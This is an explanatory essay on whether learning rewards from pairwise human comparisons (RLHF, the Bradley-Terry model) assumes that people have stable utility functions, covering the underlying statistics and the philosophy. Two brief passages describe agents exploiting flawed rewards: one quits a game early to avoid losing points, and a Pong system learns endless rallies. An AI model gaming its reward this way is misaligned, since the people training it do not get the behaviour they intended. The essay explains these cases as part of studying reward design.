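# Does learning from pairwise comparisons presuppose that people have stable utility functions?

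## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for success. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text in answer to a prompt, and for some prompts, such as a sum, a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example where no such check exists, in which two models each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still pick one. This kind of judgement is a pairwise comparison, and the person a developer pays or asks to make it is an annotator.

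A comparison records only which of two answers, such as two poems, a person preferred. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, needs a number for every answer, including answers that no person has read. Developers use a statistical formula, usually the Bradley-Terry model, to turn comparisons into these numbers. Some researchers think the formula assumes that annotators have a fixed scale of value, while others think it only summarises their choices.

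### From a prompt to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method work with large neural networks. They showed annotators pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

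Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to the language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages that became the standard method. First, annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. Next, annotators compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the results of these comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model on new prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers.

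*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, includes a comparison from a public dataset that illustrates the middle stage. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One system answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the longer answer. The training data includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the preference, so the record is the same whether the user cared about the right name, the caution or the length.

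The label also depends on the conditions under which the annotator made the judgement. Ouyang and colleagues' roughly 40 annotators worked from written instructions and tried to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, cultural context and ambiguity as further influences on a label. Christiano and colleagues let annotators declare two clips equally good, and counted that as half a vote for each, but they left a pair out of the fit when an annotator could not compare the clips.

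The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the numbers it gives to two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns them into a choice probability, that is, how often people would choose A over B if the same comparison came up again and again:

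P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. The gap is the log odds of the choice, so each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

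No annotator ever supplies a score. The scores come out of the fit, which looks for the values of r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently scores poem A one point above poem B. The formula then gives an annotator a 0.73 probability of picking A and a 0.27 probability of picking B. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. In training, a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick A, these effects cancel (73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73 are both about 19.7) and the gap stays at one point. In real training data the same pair seldom comes up a hundred times, so the model also has to learn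 from similar pairs.

This much disagreement is common. In the OpenAI project, annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. That this matches the figure above is a coincidence. If every pair of answers had a gap of one point and annotators chose independently, two of them would agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the answers their annotators had written scored 0 on average. The comparisons also don't determine how a poem's score of 4 relates to a recipe's score of 3, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

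Once the reward model is trained, the last stage needs no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts. The language model writes an answer, the reward model gives it a score (the learned reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same formula but fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

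RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it after imitation of good answers and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. He says it mainly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so the learned reward has the most influence where its scores are hardest to check.

### What a utility function is, and what could make it stable

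A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option always gets the higher number. If someone prefers poem A to B and B to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. If the same person also prefers C to A, no numbers can represent their preferences. Economists rely on theorems that give the conditions under which such numbers exist. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, covers choices between gambles. It shows that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms of rationality chooses as if to maximise the average of some utility function. In that setting, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order.

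A learned reward looks like a utility function because both assign a number to every option. But a utility function describes someone who always chooses the option with the higher number, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time when the scores differ by one point. Calling the score a person's utility therefore requires an assumption about those choices, for instance that they are mistakes and the person's underlying preference is stable.

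The reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as inputs. It has no input for the date, how someone put the question to the annotator, or the other answers on the screen. Each omission corresponds to a different possible meaning of "stable".

A preference is stable over time if an annotator who picks poem A on Monday would pick it again on Friday. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning was developed using rewards that are fixed for a given situation, whereas human preferences drift. They may drift within a single shift, as an annotator works through a long series of examples that are treated as independent when the reward model is fitted.

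An annotator's preference is stable under different wordings if they favour the same poem when asked which one to keep and when asked which one to throw out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) count framing effects, where the wording changes the choice, among the systematic ways people depart from the standard models of choice. The way a screen presents the options can also influence which one people prefer.

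An annotator's preference for A over B is stable across comparisons if it holds whatever the other options are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model that an answer gets the same reward regardless of the alternatives. This matters in practice when annotators rank nine answers at once and the developers then treat each pair as if the annotators had compared it separately.

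A person can be stable in one of these ways and not in another. For example, someone might answer a question the same way every week but answer differently whenever its wording changes.

### Three things "presuppose" can mean

Critics take the missing inputs as a claim about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO both assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and that most alignment methods wrongly treat preferences as static. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a "strong assumption" that a single reward determines what people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

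Defenders reply that a summary can leave something out without denying that it exists. A table of average monthly rainfall, for example, doesn't imply that every April is alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process. It recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by its downstream results, without reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Even Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, who are critical of much in RLHF, describe the reward model in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values.

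The technical literature contains wording that supports either side. Liu and colleagues describe comparisons as partial observations of an underlying utility function. Christiano and colleagues write that the reward estimate can be used to predict preferences if it is viewed as a "latent factor" behind the annotator's judgements.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "presuppose", which can stand for any of three questions:

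1. What must be true for the fit to run?
2. What must be true for the result to count as someone's utility?
3. What must be true for it to be right to optimise that result?

If 73 of 100 annotators choose goldfish poem A over poem B, fitting a reward model to their labels gives A a score one point higher. The same method would work on labels from coin tosses, and with enough of them the gap would be near zero. The count alone can't show whether the one-point gap measures a difference in anyone's utility. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators leaned towards A but wavered, or if 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B. Optimising the score raises a further issue, because it trains a model to write more poems like A for people other than the annotators, in reply to prompts the annotators never saw.

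## The defence that a comparison is only a way of asking

Defenders of learning from comparisons can accept nearly everything critics say about people and still argue that designers never needed people to have stable preferences. On this view, designers wanted to find out which outputs people favour, and asking about two at a time worked better than the alternatives. Defenders can add that nobody needs to settle what a preference is if the resulting system does what people wanted.

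### Why designers ask for comparisons

The obvious alternative, writing the reward by hand, often goes wrong. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what formula could capture good behaviour by a household robot or a self-driving car in city traffic. They cite agents that found loopholes in hand-written rewards, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but many tasks are too hard to demonstrate well, and people don't always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

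That leaves asking people to judge. A rating seems to carry more information than a choice, because a 6 and a 3 show which answer is better and by how much. Anyone can turn ratings into comparisons afterwards, so asking for ratings seems to lose nothing.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested both ways of asking in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 people, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose between pairs. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons, which did worse than the direct choices in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Advertising taglines have no correct answer, so there the researchers counted disagreements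 between people, and the gap was small (31% against 29%). Choosing was also faster in every task.

If people compared two circles by estimating each area and then checking which number was larger, comparisons derived from their estimates should have been as accurate as their direct comparisons. Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare in this way. This helps the defence, since it suggests that a choice need not come from reading two values off an inner scale. But it doesn't rule out such a scale, because someone may see clearly that one circle is larger and still be bad at expressing either one's size as a percentage.

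The evidence on judgements of quality points the same way, though the effect is smaller. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to both rate and compare Chinese paintings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. Each expert made about 3,000 comparisons and 250 ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

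Professional translators gained less from comparing. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested three ways of judging machine translations of similar quality. When translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, their agreement was about 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German, on a scale where 0 means chance. When they chose the better of two, it was 0.24 for both. The researchers estimated that choosing also cost about a third less, which was a stronger argument for it. Agreement was highest (0.25 and 0.36) when translators saw both versions and marked the errors.

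Some of the more impressive agreement figures come from easy pairs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people agreed on 95% of comparisons between captioned images, while their ratings correlated at only 0.65. These are different statistics, and most of the pairs differed by about two points or more on a five-point scale.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. Each one supplies a single bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommend them only where people make few enough mistakes to compensate. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that with so little information per label, a reward model can end up rewarding the wrong feature of the preferred option. Zhao and colleagues could use comparisons to rank paintings of the same kind, but not to tell whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, so they had to use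 ratings to fix the scale. Without the ratings, two standard methods for turning the same comparisons into scores gave noticeably different results.

### The score as a latent factor

Christiano and colleagues gave the same practical reason in 2017. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they published no figures for this. They also tested how well a system learned from each kind of label, using a program that knew the true reward to supply the labels. For simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. For Atari games, neither kind was consistently better.

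Their description of the learned reward as a latent factor was conditional. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for the observed replies. An Elo rating accounts for a chess player's results in the same way, and nobody thinks a rating of 2,400 measures an amount of something inside the player.

Their test of success was also conditional. By their definition, a reward function generates a person's preferences when the person prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward. Where they knew such a function, as in an Atari game with a score, they could check the trained system against it. For the backflip they had no such function, so they watched the robot and judged whether it was doing backflips. That success doesn't depend on whether anyone has a utility function for backflips.

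Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to allow for careless replies. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which gives:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

With a gap of one point, the allowance lowers the predicted share choosing A only from 73% to 71%. It matters more for lopsided pairs, because the plain formula's prediction approaches 100% as the gap grows, while the prediction with the allowance never exceeds 95%. Suppose the reward model scores one clip eight points above another and a tired annotator picks the wrong one. Under the plain formula, this answer produces a loss of about 8, and fitting the model will distort other scores to reduce it. With the allowance, the loss is about 3, and widening the gap further hardly raises it.

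They justified the allowance by saying that people make errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. This is awkward for the pragmatic defence, because a reply can be an error only if there was a correct reply. The correct reply might be the preference the annotator would have expressed after a closer look, but that brings back a preference that exists before the reply. Or the task description might determine the correct reply. The contractors worked from a description of one or two sentences, and a reply could be wrong by that description whatever the contractor personally liked. A defender can accept this second reading without saying anything about utility.

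### Judging a model by its predictions

Philosophers call the general position instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and its parts need not correspond to anything real. Economists know it best from Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). In Friedman's example, an observer can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player solves equations about angles and speeds. The player doesn't solve them, but this doesn't make the predictions any worse. In the same way, annotators might choose as if they were comparing two noisy scores.

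Some economists go further and say that utility was never meant to describe a mind. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view against colleagues who wanted to test economic theory with brain scans and psychological measurements. For Gul and Pesendorfer, saying that someone maximises utility means that their choices follow a certain pattern, which the utility function summarises. Findings about the brain can't refute this claim, because it isn't about the brain. This tradition, known as revealed preference, gives defenders of RLHF a respectable precedent for calling the score a summary. However, a utility function can summarise people's choices only if those choices follow the pattern.

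AI developers often behave like instrumentalists without arguing for instrumentalism. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert observes that they call a preference model good when it helps with the downstream task, not when it is accurate about the people behind the data. He means this as a criticism, and adds that nobody has a guarantee that these models "even remotely match our actual preferences". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the fit requires only that the reward model rank pairs correctly. This slightly understates the requirement, because a reward model that scored every preferred answer only slightly higher than its rival would rank all the pairs correctly and still have a loss of about 0.69 per pair, the same as one that gave every answer an equal score.

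The philosopher Daniel Hausman has objected to both parts of the economists' position. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) he argues that choices can't define preferences, because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, and it would be absurd to infer that he prefers death to a life with her. The same problem arises in labelling. An annotator who thinks that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa may pick the answer that names him, despite wanting correct answers. To predict what this annotator would choose after looking it up, a model has to separate the belief from the preference, but a single score combines them.

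Hausman's earlier essay *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) criticizes Friedman. Someone buying a used car may care only about how it will run, but still has reason to look at the engine after a good test drive, because the drive covered only a few roads. A reward model is similar, because developers use it to score answers that nobody has compared.

An experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. When they gathered all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely. The early comparisons didn't cover the kind of play that the system later discovered. Fickle annotators did not cause the failure, because the labels came from a program with the true reward.

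The instrumentalist can fairly reply that we should keep testing the reward model. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model could be trained on the system's new behaviour as it appeared. This reply doesn't appeal to an inner utility, but it does rely on some regularity in what people choose, since their earlier choices help to predict later ones only if much the same considerations govern both.

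### Labels that no person supplied

Developers now use the procedure on comparisons made by AI models. Lambert writes that an AI model supplied the judgements in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods. Developers use AI models partly because they are cheap. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They compared its judgements with the majority view of three people. It agreed with the majority 60.5% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. A fourth person agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time.

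Two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on preference pairs labelled without even an AI judge. Lambert reports that both teams took the preferred answers from a large version of Qwen 3 and the rejected answers from a version about fifty times smaller. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better in every pair. Training then used these pairs just as it would have used an annotator's choices.

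So a score can be fitted even when there is no person whose utility it could be. This is strong evidence for the defence as an account of the fitting, but it helps less in explaining what the result means. An AI judge is useful mainly because its choices resemble people's, so a developer who uses one may still be relying indirectly on human preferences. With the Qwen pairs, the score most literally measures how much an answer resembles the larger model's work. Whether that resemblance counts as quality depends on facts about the two models that the formula does not include.

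### Summed reward and regret

Calling a comparison "only a way of asking" also suggests that the question doesn't affect the reply. To test this, researchers need to know what people value before asking them, which is usually impossible. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching every participant the scoring rules of a simple game. A delivery vehicle moves around a grid. It loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 points for reaching a red marker, which ends the game.

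Participants chose between two short paths, and they might have been judging at least two things. The usual formula, which Christiano and colleagues applied to their video clips, adds up the reward along each path and compares the totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this summed reward "partial return". The rival model uses regret, which measures how far the moves in a path fall short of the best moves available.

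The two can differ sharply. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the marker, so the best possible result is 50 − 10 = 40 points. In path A it makes three moves away from the marker and picks up a coin. In path B it makes three moves towards the marker.

| | Reward within the path | Best further reward | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 13 = 37 | 35 | 5 |
| Path B | −3 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 40 | 0 |

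Path A's summed reward is one point higher, so the usual formula predicts that 73% of people will choose it. Path B's regret is five points lower, so the regret formula predicts that more than 99% will choose B. If people do choose B and a developer fits summed reward to their choices, the learned reward will be wrong, even if every participant is sincere and perfectly consistent. To match the choices, it will have to give the coin a negative value or give points to squares merely for being near the marker.

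Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Knox and others (2022), who found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Hatgis-Kessell's team tested whether they could move people towards either model without changing the points. They tried showing participants each path's summed reward or regret, teaching them to calculate it, and changing the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage choices based on regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

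They measured success by checking whether the target formula predicted the replies better than it predicted those of a control group. They also fitted a reward to the replies and checked how often it led to near-optimal play in the real game.

| What the researchers changed | Target | Participants (changed / control) | Replies closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
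| Showed the figure for each path | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changed the wording | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
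| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The first result is the cleanest, because the researchers never told participants to use the figures on the screen, and the figures changed their choices anyway. But a real developer couldn't show these figures, because calculating them requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. Training is practical, but the researchers also changed the question to match the training, so the effect isn't due to training alone. The regret training didn't carry over when participants moved to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because even untrained participants' choices were closer to regret than trained participants' choices were to summed reward.

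The effect of wording was small, and with nine people in each group a few individuals could account for much of it. A follow-up suggests that the effect is also hard to control. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would weigh how each path had turned out as well as the points earned along the way. The replies showed no significant shift in that direction, but did shift significantly towards regret.

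Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between these models largely disappear when there is only one step to judge, as with a chatbot's answer to a single prompt, rather than a path across a grid. Bansal and colleagues provide closer evidence for text. They collected both ratings and choices for the same answers, and the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons, counting a tie in one format and a choice in the other as a disagreement. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 59.4%. Psychologists have long known of similar reversals between choosing and rating.

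Their next result is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a reward model purely by what it achieves. They used one reward model trained on comparisons and another trained on ratings to pick the best of several answers, then asked people to evaluate the picks against those of a reference model. When people evaluated by choosing, the comparison-trained reward model produced a gain of 11.2 percentage points over the unaided model, and the ratings-trained one produced a gain of 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively, so the comparison-trained model lost its large advantage and fell slightly behind. "Downstream results" therefore can't serve as a neutral test of whether to ask for comparisons or ratings, because measuring those results also requires asking people for one or the other.

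### What is left of "only"

A defender can still say that the score only summarises replies, as long as the description of the replies includes the question, the instructions and what was on the screen. Survey researchers already report how they asked about a tax when they report what the public thinks of it, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that modelling preferences should count as survey design too. They cite studies in which annotators changed their replies when they learned that the replies would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of.

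Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose keeping the formula and training people to answer in the way it requires, whereas critics who say the formula misdescribes people usually propose a better formula. Such training is harmless in the grid game, because everyone knows how many points a coin is worth and better replies are those that recover these values. When an annotator judges a poem or a piece of advice, there are no known values to check the replies against. Training might then help people express what they value, or it might replace what they value with what the trainers had in mind, and higher agreement would be consistent with both.

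The stronger reading of "only", on which the comparison reports a preference that already existed, needs more support. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that this reading assumes the annotator has a preference about the answers and the task captures it. They think this is reasonable for many comparisons, especially where one answer is clearly better. They also accept that inconsistent choices can be informative. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible.

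They make an exception for variation that follows the wording or the order of presentation. A developer can reduce the effect of random variation by collecting more replies. But if the question pushes everyone in the same direction, more replies will only narrow the uncertainty around a wrong estimate of the gap between the options.

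## What choices must look like for one score to fit them

The Bradley-Terry formula calculates the choice probability for every pair of answers from one score per answer, so its predictions for different pairs depend on one another. Suppose people choose goldfish poem A over poem B 60% of the time, and B over a third poem, C, 60% of the time. The formula then fits their choices only if they choose A over C 69.2% of the time.

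If people choose A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time, the odds in each case are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain of options, so the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a share of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69.2%. The gap between two scores is the log of the odds, so the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each log 1.5, or 0.405, and the gap between A and C must be their sum, 0.81. If people in fact choose A over C 60% of the time, or 80%, no three scores reproduce all three shares.

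### The cycle condition

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the condition for any number of options. Scores that match every choice probability exactly exist if and only if, around every cycle of options, such as A to B to C and back to A, the log odds of choosing each option over the next sum to zero. In the example, the sum is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.81 = 0. If people chose A over C only 60% of the time, the sum would be 0.405, and no scores would fit exactly.

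If scores exist, the log odds around the cycle sum to (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which is zero because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can construct the scores. We can give A the score 0 and work outwards, setting each new option's score from the log odds between it and an option that already has one. Any two routes to the same option together make a cycle, so the condition ensures that they give it the same score. As long as comparisons link all the options, choosing A's score determines all the others.

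Statisticians knew this condition long before RLHF. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the multiplication of odds to I. J. Good in 1955 and describes an equivalent condition, the product rule. In three separate comparisons, the circle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as probable as its reverse, "A beats C, C beats B, B beats A". If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 69.2% of the time, each circle has a probability of 11.1%. So the formula allows people to choose in circles sometimes, provided they do so equally often in both directions.

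The condition is much stricter than transitivity. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, majority preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. The condition also rapidly becomes more restrictive as the number of options grows. Nine options make 36 pairs but have only eight independent gaps between their scores, so eight well-chosen percentages determine the other 28.

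A person with a stable utility function who never makes a mistake also fails the test. If they prefer A to B, they choose A 100% of the time, which makes the log odds infinite, while any finite gap in scores gives a probability below 100%. Xing's result assumes that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. With large enough gaps in scores, the formula can come as close as one likes to this person's choices, but it can't match them exactly.

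The condition is usually hard to check directly in RLHF. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton point out that each answer often appears in only one pair, so developers have half as many comparisons as answers. Pairs that share no answers form no cycles. A ranking of nine answers does contain cycles, but it comes from one annotator on one occasion, so it doesn't show how often people would prefer one answer to another. Sun and colleagues contrast the sparse data in RLHF with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. The assumption still matters in RLHF because a reward model gives similar answers similar scores, which links pairs that have no answer in common.

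### Fixed utilities with random noise

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces an impression that varies at random around a fixed value, and that people pick the option with the stronger impression. Economists call this a random utility model. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to annotators and list three assumptions that together produce the Bradley-Terry formula:

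1. Every answer to a prompt has a fixed utility.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total.
3. The difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve.

An annotator with utilities u(A) and u(B) picks A if the gap u(A) − u(B) is larger than the difference in bias towards B. If that difference follows a standard logistic distribution, it falls below a number z with probability σ(z), so the annotator picks A with probability σ(u(A) − u(B)).

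The logistic assumption can look as if it was chosen to produce the desired result. It also raises a consistency problem, because an annotator's bias difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C must equal the difference between A and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues reply that the two differences aren't independent, since both include the bias for B. All three differences are logistic if each answer's bias independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the year's highest flood.

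The proof in Yellott's *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) amounts to a race between two alarm clocks. Let v(A) = e^u(A), and let A's alarm ring after a random time T(A), with a constant chance v(A) per second of going off. Then −log T(A) is exactly u(A) plus Gumbel noise, so the option with the higher noisy utility is the one whose alarm rings first. To find the probability that A rings first, add up over all times t the chance that A rings at t while B is still silent:

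P(A over B) = ∫ v(A) e^(−v(A)t) × e^(−v(B)t) dt = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by v(A) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Thurstone assumed normal noise. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that connects the two versions. If an impression reflects the average of many small stimuli, the noise is approximately normal. If it reflects the strongest of them, the noise is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, and choices follow Bradley-Terry. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from an annotator's labels which process produced them.

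Yellott also discusses a threshold model that the zoologist Richard Dawkins published in 1969. Each option has a fixed threshold, lower for better options, and a level of excitement varies at random. If the level passes only one option's threshold, the subject picks that option. If it passes both, the subject picks at random, and if it passes neither, the subject waits for another level. Each of these models gives every option a fixed value, but they make different predictions about A and C:

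| A over B, and B over C | A over C: Bradley-Terry | A over C: normal noise | A over C: thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

So fixed values alone don't guarantee that a Bradley-Terry score exists. The violations here are small, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models usually give very similar fits. In the top row, reliably telling 69.2% from 69.4% would take roughly 400,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two figures were known exactly. The difference matters more for lopsided pairs like the one in the bottom row, where C would beat A about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 193 under normal noise.

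Even a perfect fit to pairwise choices wouldn't show that the noise was Gumbel, because Yellott proved that other noise distributions, though unappealing ones, give exactly the same predictions for pairs. Choices among three options can show whether the noise is Gumbel, but only if the noise is independent across options.

In Thurstone's picture, the noise can represent changes in one person's impressions from one occasion to the next. In the version by Sun and colleagues, each annotator's choices are fully determined, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The fitted score is then the part of the utilities that annotators share, and it need not be any annotator's own utility function. For example, an annotator who firmly prefers B has higher utility for B, even if A's score is a point higher.

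### Luce's axiom and Debreu's objection

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning utilities or noise. His choice axiom requires the ratio between how often people pick two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. Suppose a reader shown three poems picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If C is removed, A and B must keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so A's share becomes 50 / 80, or 62.5%.

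To derive the Bradley-Terry formula from the axiom, let v(A) be the share A receives when every option is available. By the axiom, A's share in a choice between A and B is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)), and setting r = log v gives the formula. Luce argued for the axiom by imagining someone who first narrows the options to a smaller set and then picks from that set. He thought that for simple decisions, the overall probability of ending up with A shouldn't depend on which smaller set containing A came in between, but he accepted that for complex decisions it might.

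The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review. His example is usually retold with a red bus and a blue bus, but Debreu wrote about music, as Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model*. A listener first chooses between a Debussy quartet and a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony, then gets a third option, the same symphony under another conductor. If the listener chooses Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and has no preference between the conductors, v is 1.5 for Debussy and 1 for each Beethoven recording. With all three available, Luce's axiom gives Debussy 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%. Adding the second recording would therefore make a listener who usually chooses Debussy usually choose Beethoven. More plausibly, Debussy would stay at about 60% and the two Beethoven recordings would share the rest.

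The objection doesn't affect the pairs, because their figures (60%, 60% and 50%) satisfy the cycle condition exactly. Blavatskyy's model keeps Luce's form for pairs and avoids the objection in three-way choices. With these numbers, it gives Debussy 60% and each Beethoven 20%. But because the model uses only the utilities, it would also wrongly treat a jazz record as a duplicate if the listener liked it exactly as much as the Beethoven.

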